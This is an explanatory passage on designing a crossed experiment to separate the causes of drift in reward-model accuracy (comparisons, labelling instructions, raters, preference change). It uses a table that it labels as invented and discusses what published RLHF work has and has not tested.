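Anchors show whether the same people's judgements changed, but not how much the other causes contributed to drift. For that, a developer could have earlier and new raters label old and new comparisons under old and new instructions, which makes eight combinations. It would then test one old reward model on the labels from each. These invented accuracies show how to read the results:

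| Comparisons | Instructions | Earlier raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 70% | 69% |
| Old | New | 67% | 66% |
| New | Old | 64% | 63% |
| New | New | 60% | 58% |

Suppose the reward model was 71% accurate on the labels that the earlier raters originally gave to the old comparisons, and its accuracy has since fallen 13 points to 58%. When those raters label the old comparisons again under the old instructions, accuracy is 70%. This one-point drop could reflect preference change. From 70%, changing only the comparisons lowers accuracy by six points to 64%, changing only the instructions lowers it by three, and changing only the raters lowers it by one.

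These add up to 11 points. The other two arise because the changes reinforce one another. In this example, when earlier raters label the comparisons, the new instructions cause a three-point drop on the old comparisons and a four-point drop on the new ones, perhaps because raters rely more on the instructions when pairs are close. A developer that changed one thing at a time and added up the effects would miss this interaction.

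With 1,000 labels per combination, differences between combinations would have a standard error of about two points, so the one-point effects in the table would be too small to distinguish from noise. The developer should also compare each earlier rater's new labels with that person's original ones, since reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracies.

Raters can't forget rules they have already learned, so each rater from an earlier round should work under only one set of instructions in the experiment, chosen at random. Even then, some raters assigned the old rules may apply newer ones from habit.

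None of Anthropic's 2022 paper, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Meta's reports on Llama 2 and its chat characters includes a crossed experiment. Each published test changes part of the design. OpenAI predicted the labels of new raters under the same rules, Meta tested old reward models on new comparisons without recording who had labelled them, and Dsouza and Kovatchev gave the same students two different questions.

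Developers may have run crossed experiments privately. Outsiders would find such experiments difficult because they rarely see the labelling instructions, and Lambert describes the link between a company's written rules, its data and its models' behaviour as largely unaudited. However, OpenAI released its InstructGPT labelling instructions in 2022, and although it later deleted them, Lambert recovered a copy and put it online. Researchers could have new raters judge old material, Anthropic's public comparisons, under those instructions and under a revised set. They could not bring back the original raters, so to measure preference change they would have to start their own panel and return to it months later.
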